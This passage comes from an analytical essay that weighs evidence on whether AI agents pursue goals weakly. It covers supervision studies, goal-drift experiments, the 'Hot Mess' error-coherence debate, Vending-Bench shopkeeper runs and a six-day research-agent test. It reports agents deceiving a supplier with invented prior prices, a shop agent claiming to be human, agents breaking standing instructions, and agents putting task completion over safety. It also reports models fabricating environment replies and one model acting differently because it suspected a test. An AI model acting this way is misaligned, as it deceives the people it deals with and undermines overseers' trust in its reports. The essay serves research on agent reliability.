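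Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, has a similar result. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. The difference remained when the researchers compared people doing the same kind of work with the same family of models. How long an agent works before a person steps in therefore depends partly on how well that person understands the job.

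*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks in which a simulated user began with incomplete instructions, then gradually revealed the other requirements and criticized the agent's work. The strongest models completed roughly half as many tasks as they did with full instructions from the start. Part of this drop could reflect weak agency, since the agents had to keep pursuing a goal while the user added to it. But the agents often persevered and recovered most of what the user wanted, and they could not have met requirements that the user had not yet mentioned.

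Better agents seem to need less correction. *SWE-Together* (2026), which turned real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, found a strong negative correlation between an agent's performance and the number of corrections it needed. If this continues, premise 2 will become less true as models improve. But as with longer time horizons, this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that agents hold their goals more firmly.

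Premise 2 is accurate for much of the work companies give to agents, especially where nobody can check the result quickly. It is too strong as a general claim about late 2026, because many programmers now let agents work without approving each step.

### Why engineers might go on supervising

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) expect people to keep supervising agents even if the agents become much better. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and being accountable for it. They call this the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They think agents have already taken over most of the building, while people still do most of the deciding and delivering.

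Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding agents led these developers to write eight times as many lines of code, but to put out only 30 percent more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked into layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, and found more ordinary causes. Snap, for example, was losing money, and an activist investor was demanding cuts. Employment of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that growth is about 3 percentage points a year slower than it would have been without AI.

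Narayanan and Kapoor think that today's agents are too unreliable for companies to release important code without fully testing and understanding it. But they say that the outer layers have been hard to automate for reasons other than limited capability. Deciding what to build requires knowledge of users, markets and the company's priorities, and law and professional norms can keep people accountable for what they deliver. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting and is needed however well it lifts. Like the controls in their 2025 essay, this kind of supervision would make sense even if agents had perfectly steady goals.

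The strongest reply is that engineers could keep their jobs while supervising each task much less. Accountability requires someone to answer for the result, and a company can answer for work nobody inspected closely. AI also seems to be moving into the outer layers. Willison (2026) agrees with the essay that deep human understanding remains the key to his value, but finds that AI helps him decide and verify too. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

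Other agents can also do some of the supervising. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes a night in which agents added 11 features to his note-taking app in 14.6 hours. For each feature, a manager agent approved a plan, a second agent wrote the code, two more reviewed it, and the manager added the finished feature to the app. This is one programmer's account of a small app, where a bad release would do little harm.

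Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that once AI can make a certain decision, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage over its competitors, so people move on to harder decisions. This may explain why engineers will still have work. It also implies that agents will need less help with any particular task, and premise 2 is about how much help they need.

The essay's evidence on unsupervised "vibe coding" has also changed. It cites an early version of SWE-chat, in which 44 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the programmers' saved work, and vibe-coded work introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. With more data, Baumann and colleagues now put these figures at 59 percent and 3.8 times. Sessions they classify as vibe coding, in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the saved code, rose from under 20 percent of all sessions in February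 to over 50 percent in recent months. Yet users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can stay in control when an agent does nearly all the writing.

### Whether commercial use is a fair test

Premise 4 assumes that sellers would supply more persistent agents if they could, but some choose not to. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and the builders in Pan and colleagues' study gave up some capability in exchange for control. An agent may stop often because customers want it to.

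Commercial use can also understate what a system can do, because cost, law and caution limit how people use it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared how people use Codex inside and outside OpenAI. In one week of June 2026, almost 29 percent of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. On a typical day, a user at the 99th percentile within OpenAI ran agents for about 71 hours, added up across all their agents.

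Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. OpenAI's employees can use the tools without limits, know them well and share advice about them. An outside company's record with agents therefore partly reflects its budget, rules and experience. The comparison has limits, because an agent can run for hours and still fail, and because OpenAI sells Codex.

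Outside users are giving agents larger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that this share was 25.6 percent in a small sample of users. An AI model estimated the task lengths, and the figure includes requests the agent failed to complete.

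Products can also make a system look better than it is. Builders choose tasks that agents already do fairly well, limit the agent's options and write instructions for the exceptions they have met. In Pan and colleagues' survey, about one system in eight had standing instructions of more than 10,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Interviews suggested that such instructions grow as builders add rules and special cases. These limits and instructions may make an agent seem to hold its goal steadily by removing most of its opportunities to lose it. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data from business customers and developers were for software engineering, where tests catch many errors.

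Failures are also more likely to be missing from the record. Pan and colleagues focused on systems that had reached a pilot or full use, so they left out projects that companies had abandoned earlier. Baumann and colleagues could study only the sessions that programmers had logged and shared. They calculated that if 30 percent of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them as complete failures, including them would lower the average success rating from 73 to 51 out of 100.

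There is no reason to think these opposing distortions cancel out. Restrictions hide how long an agent could work alone, and careful tuning makes it hard to see how it would behave on an unfamiliar task. Commercial use is therefore a better test of usefulness than of agency. Testing agency would require giving the system an unfamiliar task and enough freedom to go wrong, and few businesses would pay for that.

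### New employees and surgeons

Heavy supervision is compatible with strong agency, since organizations closely supervise many people whose commitment nobody doubts. A new employee's work needs checking because she doesn't yet know how the company does things. Hospitals supervise even experienced surgeons because a small slip can kill a patient. Nurses count the sponges before the surgeon closes the wound, and colleagues review unexpected deaths.

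Unlike a new employee, who remembers corrections and so needs fewer of them over time, an agent starts each new job with only what its training and scaffold provide. In Anthropic's study, the users were the ones who gained experience. Replacing the model can even undo progress. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones could break their systems.

An AI agent has no license to lose if it is careless, as a surgeon does, and the people who deployed it take the blame for its mistakes. They therefore have more reason to check its work, whatever its goals are. A fault in one model can also affect every company that uses it, whereas one surgeon's bad habit mostly affects her own patients.

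People also have independent evidence that employees and surgeons can pursue goals, because they have seen such people finish degrees, raise children and keep promises over many years. For AI agents, that ability is what is in dispute. The comparison shows that a heavily supervised agent could still have strong agency, but it gives no reason to think it does.

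## Goal-directedness and whether failures are evidence against it

According to Premise 3, agents fail because their agency is weak, but failure rates alone cannot show whether an agent has weak goals or poor skills. Since early 2025, researchers have looked for other ways to tell the two apart, mostly in small artificial worlds where they can set the agent's goal and measure its abilities.

### Goals, skills and some hard cases

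Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. Coherence is the degree to which its actions, across situations and over time, fit one stable set of goals. A chess player is goal-directed if she looks for the best move in order to win. She is coherent if her other choices also fit that aim, such as studying her losses and going to bed early before a tournament. Her capability is how well she can play, and her reliability is how little her play varies from game to game.

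An AI agent could be highly goal-directed without being coherent. Suppose it does all it can to approve refunds under one company's instructions and all it can to refuse them under another's. It pursues each goal well, but no single goal explains both runs, except perhaps the goal of following instructions.

In lectures published in 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel described two signs of goal-directed behavior that can be identified without assuming that the animal or machine has a mind. One is persistence, where the system returns to its course after something disturbs it. The other is plasticity, where it can reach the same end by different routes. A migrating bird shows persistence when it corrects its heading after a storm, and plasticity when it flies around a mountain instead of over it.

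The biologist Daniel McShea later used the same two signs and treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree. He argued that a system's direction usually comes from something larger that surrounds it, as when a chemical gradient leads a bacterium to food. AI agents fit this account well, since the scaffold puts the task back into the model's prompt at every step.

A thermostat is persistent, because it turns the heating back on whenever the room cools. It has almost no plasticity, because it keeps sending the same signal if the boiler breaks. It uses every ability it has to keep the room warm, so by the definition above it is fully goal-directed. But it has so few abilities that being goal-directed doesn't give it much agency.

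A chess beginner who badly wants to win will still lose most of her games. Her losses show that she lacks skill. To find out whether she wants to win, one would have to see whether she plays on after losing her queen and tries something different next time.

It can be hard to tell whether a tired expert lacks an ability or is failing to use it. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, which is what she actually says, perhaps while tired or distracted. In these terms, a chess master who overlooks an easy win late at night has the competence to find it but performs badly. She is failing to use her ability as measured in the morning, but she may be using all the ability she has left at midnight. The same problem arises with a language model that does a step well in isolation but badly in the middle of a long job.

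Some of the behavior in the Princeton reliability study fits Nagel's signs of goal-directedness. Most agents kept succeeding when the researchers made tools fail, which looks like persistence, although the software's own retries hid most of the faults. Variation in the order of an agent's actions can be plasticity, even though it lowers the consistency score, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave that score out for open-ended creative work. They also found that Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions on harder questions, as we would expect if they were trying to succeed. Sensitivity to rewording is evidence against goal-directedness, because an agent with a firm goal should pursue it equally well however the customer phrases the request, provided it understands each version.

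### Do models use the abilities they have?

To separate weak goals from poor skills, one can measure the skills first. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested models on the parts of a task and then asked whether they used the same abilities on the whole. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (*A* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*)

where *A* is the model's average score on the task, *B* is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and *F* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model that does as well as its abilities allow gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

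In one of their four tasks, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 percent, so a careful agent would measure every block several times. The researchers calculated *F* in three steps:

1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded how far off its estimates were.
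2. They simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors from that record to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that then seemed tallest.
3. They took the average height of the simulated towers as the model's score with full use of its abilities.

With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimeters, and a tower of the two tallest is 17.5. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 centimeters, but its towers average 16.8. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

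Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness, while most of the others fell further short. Encouraging models to "really go for it" helped, but they still did worse than their abilities allowed.

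These failures are good evidence for premise 3, because the models had a skill that the task needed and did not fully use it. The study also shows that success rates are a poor measure of goal-directedness. In another task, the model had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. The software replaced 20 percent of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with unrelated text from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high goal-directedness, because they built as well during the full task as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build but did no better than the other models on the full task, so its goal-directedness was lower.

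An agent can fail often and still be highly goal-directed. Suppose an agent doing an office job finds the right invoice half the time and, when it does, copies the total correctly half the time. We would expect it to complete the job about 25 percent of the time. If it manages 24 percent, its goal-directedness is its actual success rate divided by the expected one, 0.24 / 0.25, or 0.96, assuming that random actions would never succeed. Another agent gets each part right 95 percent of the time, so we would expect it to complete about 90 percent of jobs, but it completes 60 percent. It succeeds more than twice as often as the first agent, but its goal-directedness is only about two thirds.

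The method assumes that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model was already careless when it only had to measure a block, its score would be too high. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that skips measurements may be pursuing that aim well. They also tested whether longer text alone made the models worse at measuring, but found that this did not explain the drop.

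Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025. They also tried reasoning models, but left them out of the results because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Nobody seems to have published results from the same test on newer models. The scores are therefore little evidence about the reasoning agents that companies sell now.

### Random and systematic errors

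The pattern of a model's errors might also indicate whether it has a stable goal. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while the errors of a model with no stable goal should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship program at Anthropic, to examine how very capable AI would fail. The title refers to AI that takes nonsensical actions and pursues no goal.

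The researchers usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A model whose answers vary around the right one scores 1.

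In programming tasks, automated tests pass or fail the model's code. If the code passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is *p*. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that the agent would pass a randomly chosen failed test if it tried again.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in the long attempts, even though the short and long attempts were about equally accurate.

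The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were as random or more so. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving toward it steadily.

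Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent, and will resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. This is the research that comes closest to premise 3, but its measure is poorly suited to such a broad conclusion.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum author RobertM (2026) objects that a model could make almost no errors and still count as very incoherent if those few errors were random. When a test is scored pass or fail, an agent that passes it 99 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and one that passes 1 percent of the time has 0.01. One can also apply the formula to the Princeton airline results, since the variance is a quarter of the shortfall from perfect outcome consistency. The formula gives an error-incoherence of about 0.08 for Claude 3 Haiku,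 0.13 for GPT-5.2 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the three.

RobertM also argues that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a model's inclinations. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned the wrong chemistry, and may still have the goal the examiner wants. So in most of these tests, even the systematic part of the error is weak evidence about goals.

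Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that it would still be reassuring if a model's errors were mostly random, because if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, it would not do so consistently over time or from one copy to another. In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing label and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary to describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and to present the growth of random errors on long tasks as the most robust finding.

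Even that finding may reflect the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, which would make answers vary more after long reasoning no matter what was answering. Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with at least three different causes.

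If an agent fails a task but succeeds on a second try, it had enough skill to succeed. The first time, it may have lost track of the goal, or it may have been trying hard and been unlucky, like a chess beginner who overlooks a different threat in each game. We can't tell which from the share of errors that are random. Somebody would have to read the failed attempts.

### Pulling agents away from their goals

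Experiments on goal drift, the gradual movement away from an assigned goal during a long run, test persistence more directly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the agent received prices and news and bought or sold shares. Emails and news articles contained arguments for the opposite goal but no orders to change goals. A drift score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 meant the most possible.

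When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit so that it could reduce emissions later, then switch to reducing emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drift grew with the time they had spent pursuing profit. They were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly, even after more than 100,000 tokens.

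To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction alone did not explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless ones, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were continuing a pattern in their past behavior, much as models in the adding test made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

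Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them barely drifted over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini did drift.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had led away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a longer test where the goal also changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited.

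In Nagel's terms, GPT-5.1 persisted and most of the other models did not. A model that can state its goal but keeps acting against it is probably not failing out of ignorance. Selling the old shares also took little skill, since the same models did it in other versions of the test.

Unclear instructions explain some of the drift, though. GPT-5 mini drifted when the prompt did not say that the agent must use its whole budget, including the value of shares it already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt did. The setting also mattered, since most of the models recovered from inherited drift when Menon and colleagues had them put emergency room patients in order.

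A drift score can also be ambiguous. In another of their tests, the researchers rewrote the original instructions partway through a run without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. They may not have detected the new instructions, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions. The second possibility would be a form of rigid persistence, although the score counts it as a failure to follow the new goal.

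An agent that drifts from its instructions is sometimes pursuing a different value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security, then placed comments in the code that argued for the other value. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break an instruction that went against security or privacy than one that protected it. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks.

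The company that wrote the instruction would call this unreliable, but the agent moved predictably toward values that its developer had probably trained into it. It may have been quite strongly committed to those values, though only weakly to the instruction. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy under pressure. The study is small, and the researchers admit that their instructions were somewhat contrived, but it shows that an agent can drop its assigned goal without having weak agency.

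Agents can also fail by pursuing the assigned goal too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer and found that they put finishing the task ahead of whether it was feasible or safe in 80.8 percent of cases on average. A company would record many of these cases as failures, but they are hardly evidence of weak goal-directedness.

### Looking inside the model

An agent that is wrong about the facts can look as if it has lost its goal. For example, someone who walks to the wrong station by mistake still wants to catch the train. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such cases by using a model's internal activity to work out how it represents its surroundings.

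In one study, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to move one square at a time through a grid with walls until it reached a goal square. It could see the whole grid as text. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time.

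The researchers also left a key in grids that had no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The distraction counts against firm goal pursuit, but it was mild, since the model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of these runs.

The researchers trained a small separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal only approximately, on average within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.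 Many of the agent's apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on an imprecise representation of the grid.

The figure probably overstates this, because some wrong moves would fit the reconstructed map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal. On the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right, the figure was 37.4 percent. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one (about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent), which would be unexpected if the reconstruction accurately copied what the model was using. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking a single most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the moves fitted the reconstructed map better than the real grid, but that standard is easier to meet.

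The study doesn't show that the model uses this map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, its moves did not change. They had to alter every layer at once to have an effect.

### Which failures count against goal pursuit

Together, these experiments suggest how to distinguish the causes of a failure. The table lists what each kind of failure is mainly evidence against and what one could check before attributing the failure to the agent's goals.

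| What the agent does | What it counts against | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a step every time, even when the step is the whole task | Skill | Whether it succeeds with more help on that step |
| Does a step well alone but carelessly in a larger task | Goal pursuit | Whether long text or a trained preference for brevity explains it |
| States the right goal but continues an earlier mistake | Goal pursuit | Whether clearer instructions fix it |
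| Breaks an instruction in favor of another value | Commitment to the assigned goal | Whether it also resists pressure against that value |
| Acts sensibly on a wrong picture of the situation | Knowledge | Whether correcting the picture fixes it |
| Fails on some attempts and succeeds on others | Neither skill nor goals by itself | Where the failed attempts went wrong |

If the airline agent that wrongly cancels a ticket also miscalculates the date when asked only for the date, it lacks a skill. If it calculates dates perfectly in isolation but skips the calculation when a customer is waiting, premise 3 has some support.

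Companies usually count failures and corrections without separating the rows of the table, so the commercial record by itself cannot establish premise 3. Some laboratory results do support it, especially the unused measuring skill in Everitt and colleagues' tests and the inherited drift in Menon and colleagues'. But the first result comes from models of early 2025, and the second depended on the model, the wording of the instructions and the setting. Weak goal pursuit is probably one cause of agents' failures, but these studies don't show that it is the main one.

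### Are people any more coherent?

People also drop tasks, contradict themselves and act against goals they say they have. One commenter on RobertM's post describes a person who keeps making the same kind of commitment and abandoning it, without learning from the pattern. If such incoherence were enough to make someone's agency weak, most people would have weak agency, even though they build companies and fight wars.

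The idea behind the Hot Mess paper came partly from a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, humans, organizations and AI systems to be less coherent. The survey is weak evidence because, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, only six people ranked the entities by coherence, and their rankings "differed wildly." But the objection doesn't depend on the survey, since many capable people lead disorganized lives.

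A skeptic can reply that people's lapses interrupt goals that persist without outside help. A man who gives up his diet in March may start another in June without a reminder. Several models in the drift experiments failed to return to their goal even though it was in the prompt the whole time. People also keep some aims, such as raising a child, through decades of changing circumstances, and no experiment has shown anything similar in an AI agent.

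The reply is fair, but if people have strong agency because they return to their goals, then what an agent does after a failure matters much more than how often it fails. The drift experiments lasted only a few dozen steps, and the grid and block tasks were mostly shorter, so the agents had few chances to return to their goals after failing.

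## Long autonomous runs as tests of goal pursuit

An agent that runs a shop for months, or works on one research question for six days, will meet many setbacks, and after each one it can return to its goal or abandon it. Such runs also test the agent's judgment about whether its work is good enough and when to try something else. When a long run goes badly, the agent may have lost its goal, judged badly or lacked a skill.

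### An AI shopkeeper

In June 2025, Anthropic revealed that an agent called Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been managing a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that it should earn a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers through Slack, the office's messaging service.

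Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but lost money over time. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought a better setup and better models could fix most of the problems.

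Claudius may have been pursuing a goal steadily even when it sold cubes below cost. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, and every customer who wanted a discount was asking for help. Claudius may have put that aim ahead of its assigned one of making a profit, much as the coding agents in Saebo and colleagues' tests put privacy ahead of their instructions. It may also have failed to check what the cubes had cost. The blue blazer episode is harder to explain as anything other than confusion.

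For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added tools such as customer-tracking software, and opened machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic thought changes to the setup had steadied the business. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate the shopkeeper. Because Anthropic changed the models and the setup together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

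A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices did much worse. Futurism reports that one agent ran the kiosk while another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Adding an AI supervisor evidently did not make up for the lack of judgment.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also built a simulated vending business, where no colleagues test how far they can push the agent. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Others fell into what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops, pursuing something irrelevant and rarely recovering. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window (the amount of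 text it can take in at once) filled up, so a lack of memory probably did not cause them.

Misreading a delivery schedule is a failure of skill, but a meltdown is much closer to weak agency, because the agent stops pursuing its goal after a setback and does not resume. However, that study used early models, and newer models behave differently in a harder version of the test.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock into the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, reliable ones go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent pays a daily fee of $2, and the run ends early if it cannot pay for more than 10 days in a row. One year takes 3,000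 to 6,000 messages.

Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 finished with an average of $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, shows Gemini 4 Carbon leading by mid-November 2026 with $16,484, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Astra's figure is an average over five runs, for which Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way. If even one of those runs had ended in a meltdown, the margin would almost certainly be much wider.

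Andon Labs also notes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. These models keep looking for ways to increase profit, including dishonest ones. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had been paying, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices, which suggests that it had not forgotten its goal.

Yet the best agents earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the leading score. That figure is calculated rather than taken from a person's attempt at the test, but the gap is large. An agent can stay on task all year and still stock the wrong products or pay too much for them. The leading models are therefore more likely to be limited in this test by skill or judgment than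 by persistence.

Claude Fable 5.2's result is harder to interpret. It came twelfth with $9,628, although it is one of the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 新智元, the model knew it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing the test. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and because it bargained weakly, it paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score. But a model that suspects a trap may be trying to avoid mistakes rather than make money, in which case its bank balance is a poor measure of how steadily it pursues a goal.

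Andon Labs has since moved the competition into the real world with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think of their own business ideas and try to make a profit from them. In early December 2026, all 15 ventures listed on its page were losing money. They had made 12 sales between them, and their losses ranged from $18 for a business called Exhibit Volume to $503 for Same Day Funeral Programs. New businesses commonly lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence about the agents' persistence. But they suggest that choosing a business people will pay for is harder than running one that somebody else has chosen.

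### Six days on a research question

Researchers often have no measure of progress as clear as a shopkeeper's bank balance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, tested agents on such work with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

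They did this with two papers. The question in one was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The task in the other was to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect, without access to the correct answers, when TabPFN became much less accurate on new data.

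Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 in model credits, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It also had an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper, and the agent could send drafts to three outside reviewing services. The agents had five days at first, and the researchers added a sixth when both drafts fell short of the agents' own standard.

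The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, and the TabPFN paper scored 1, the lowest grade. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and the writing so full of qualifications that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

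Both reviewers did find something to like. The agents' early ideas resembled the ones the authors had started with, and Africa thought a minor result in the personality paper was significant. In that result, a model trained on the style of harmful answers, but not their content, did not begin to misbehave more generally.

The agents also did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and collected reviews from websites and email. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked for more readable drafts, but did none of the research. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

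Kirgis and colleagues then read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The table gives an example of each, with the most likely diagnosis.

| Failure | Example | What probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of what makes research publishable | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | Judgment |
| Uncreative response to problems | They answered basic criticisms by adding caveats | Judgment or skill |
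| Poor backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never changed course in the days that remained | Judgment |
| Poor awareness of resources | One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline | Judgment or goal pursuit |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | Goal pursuit or memory |

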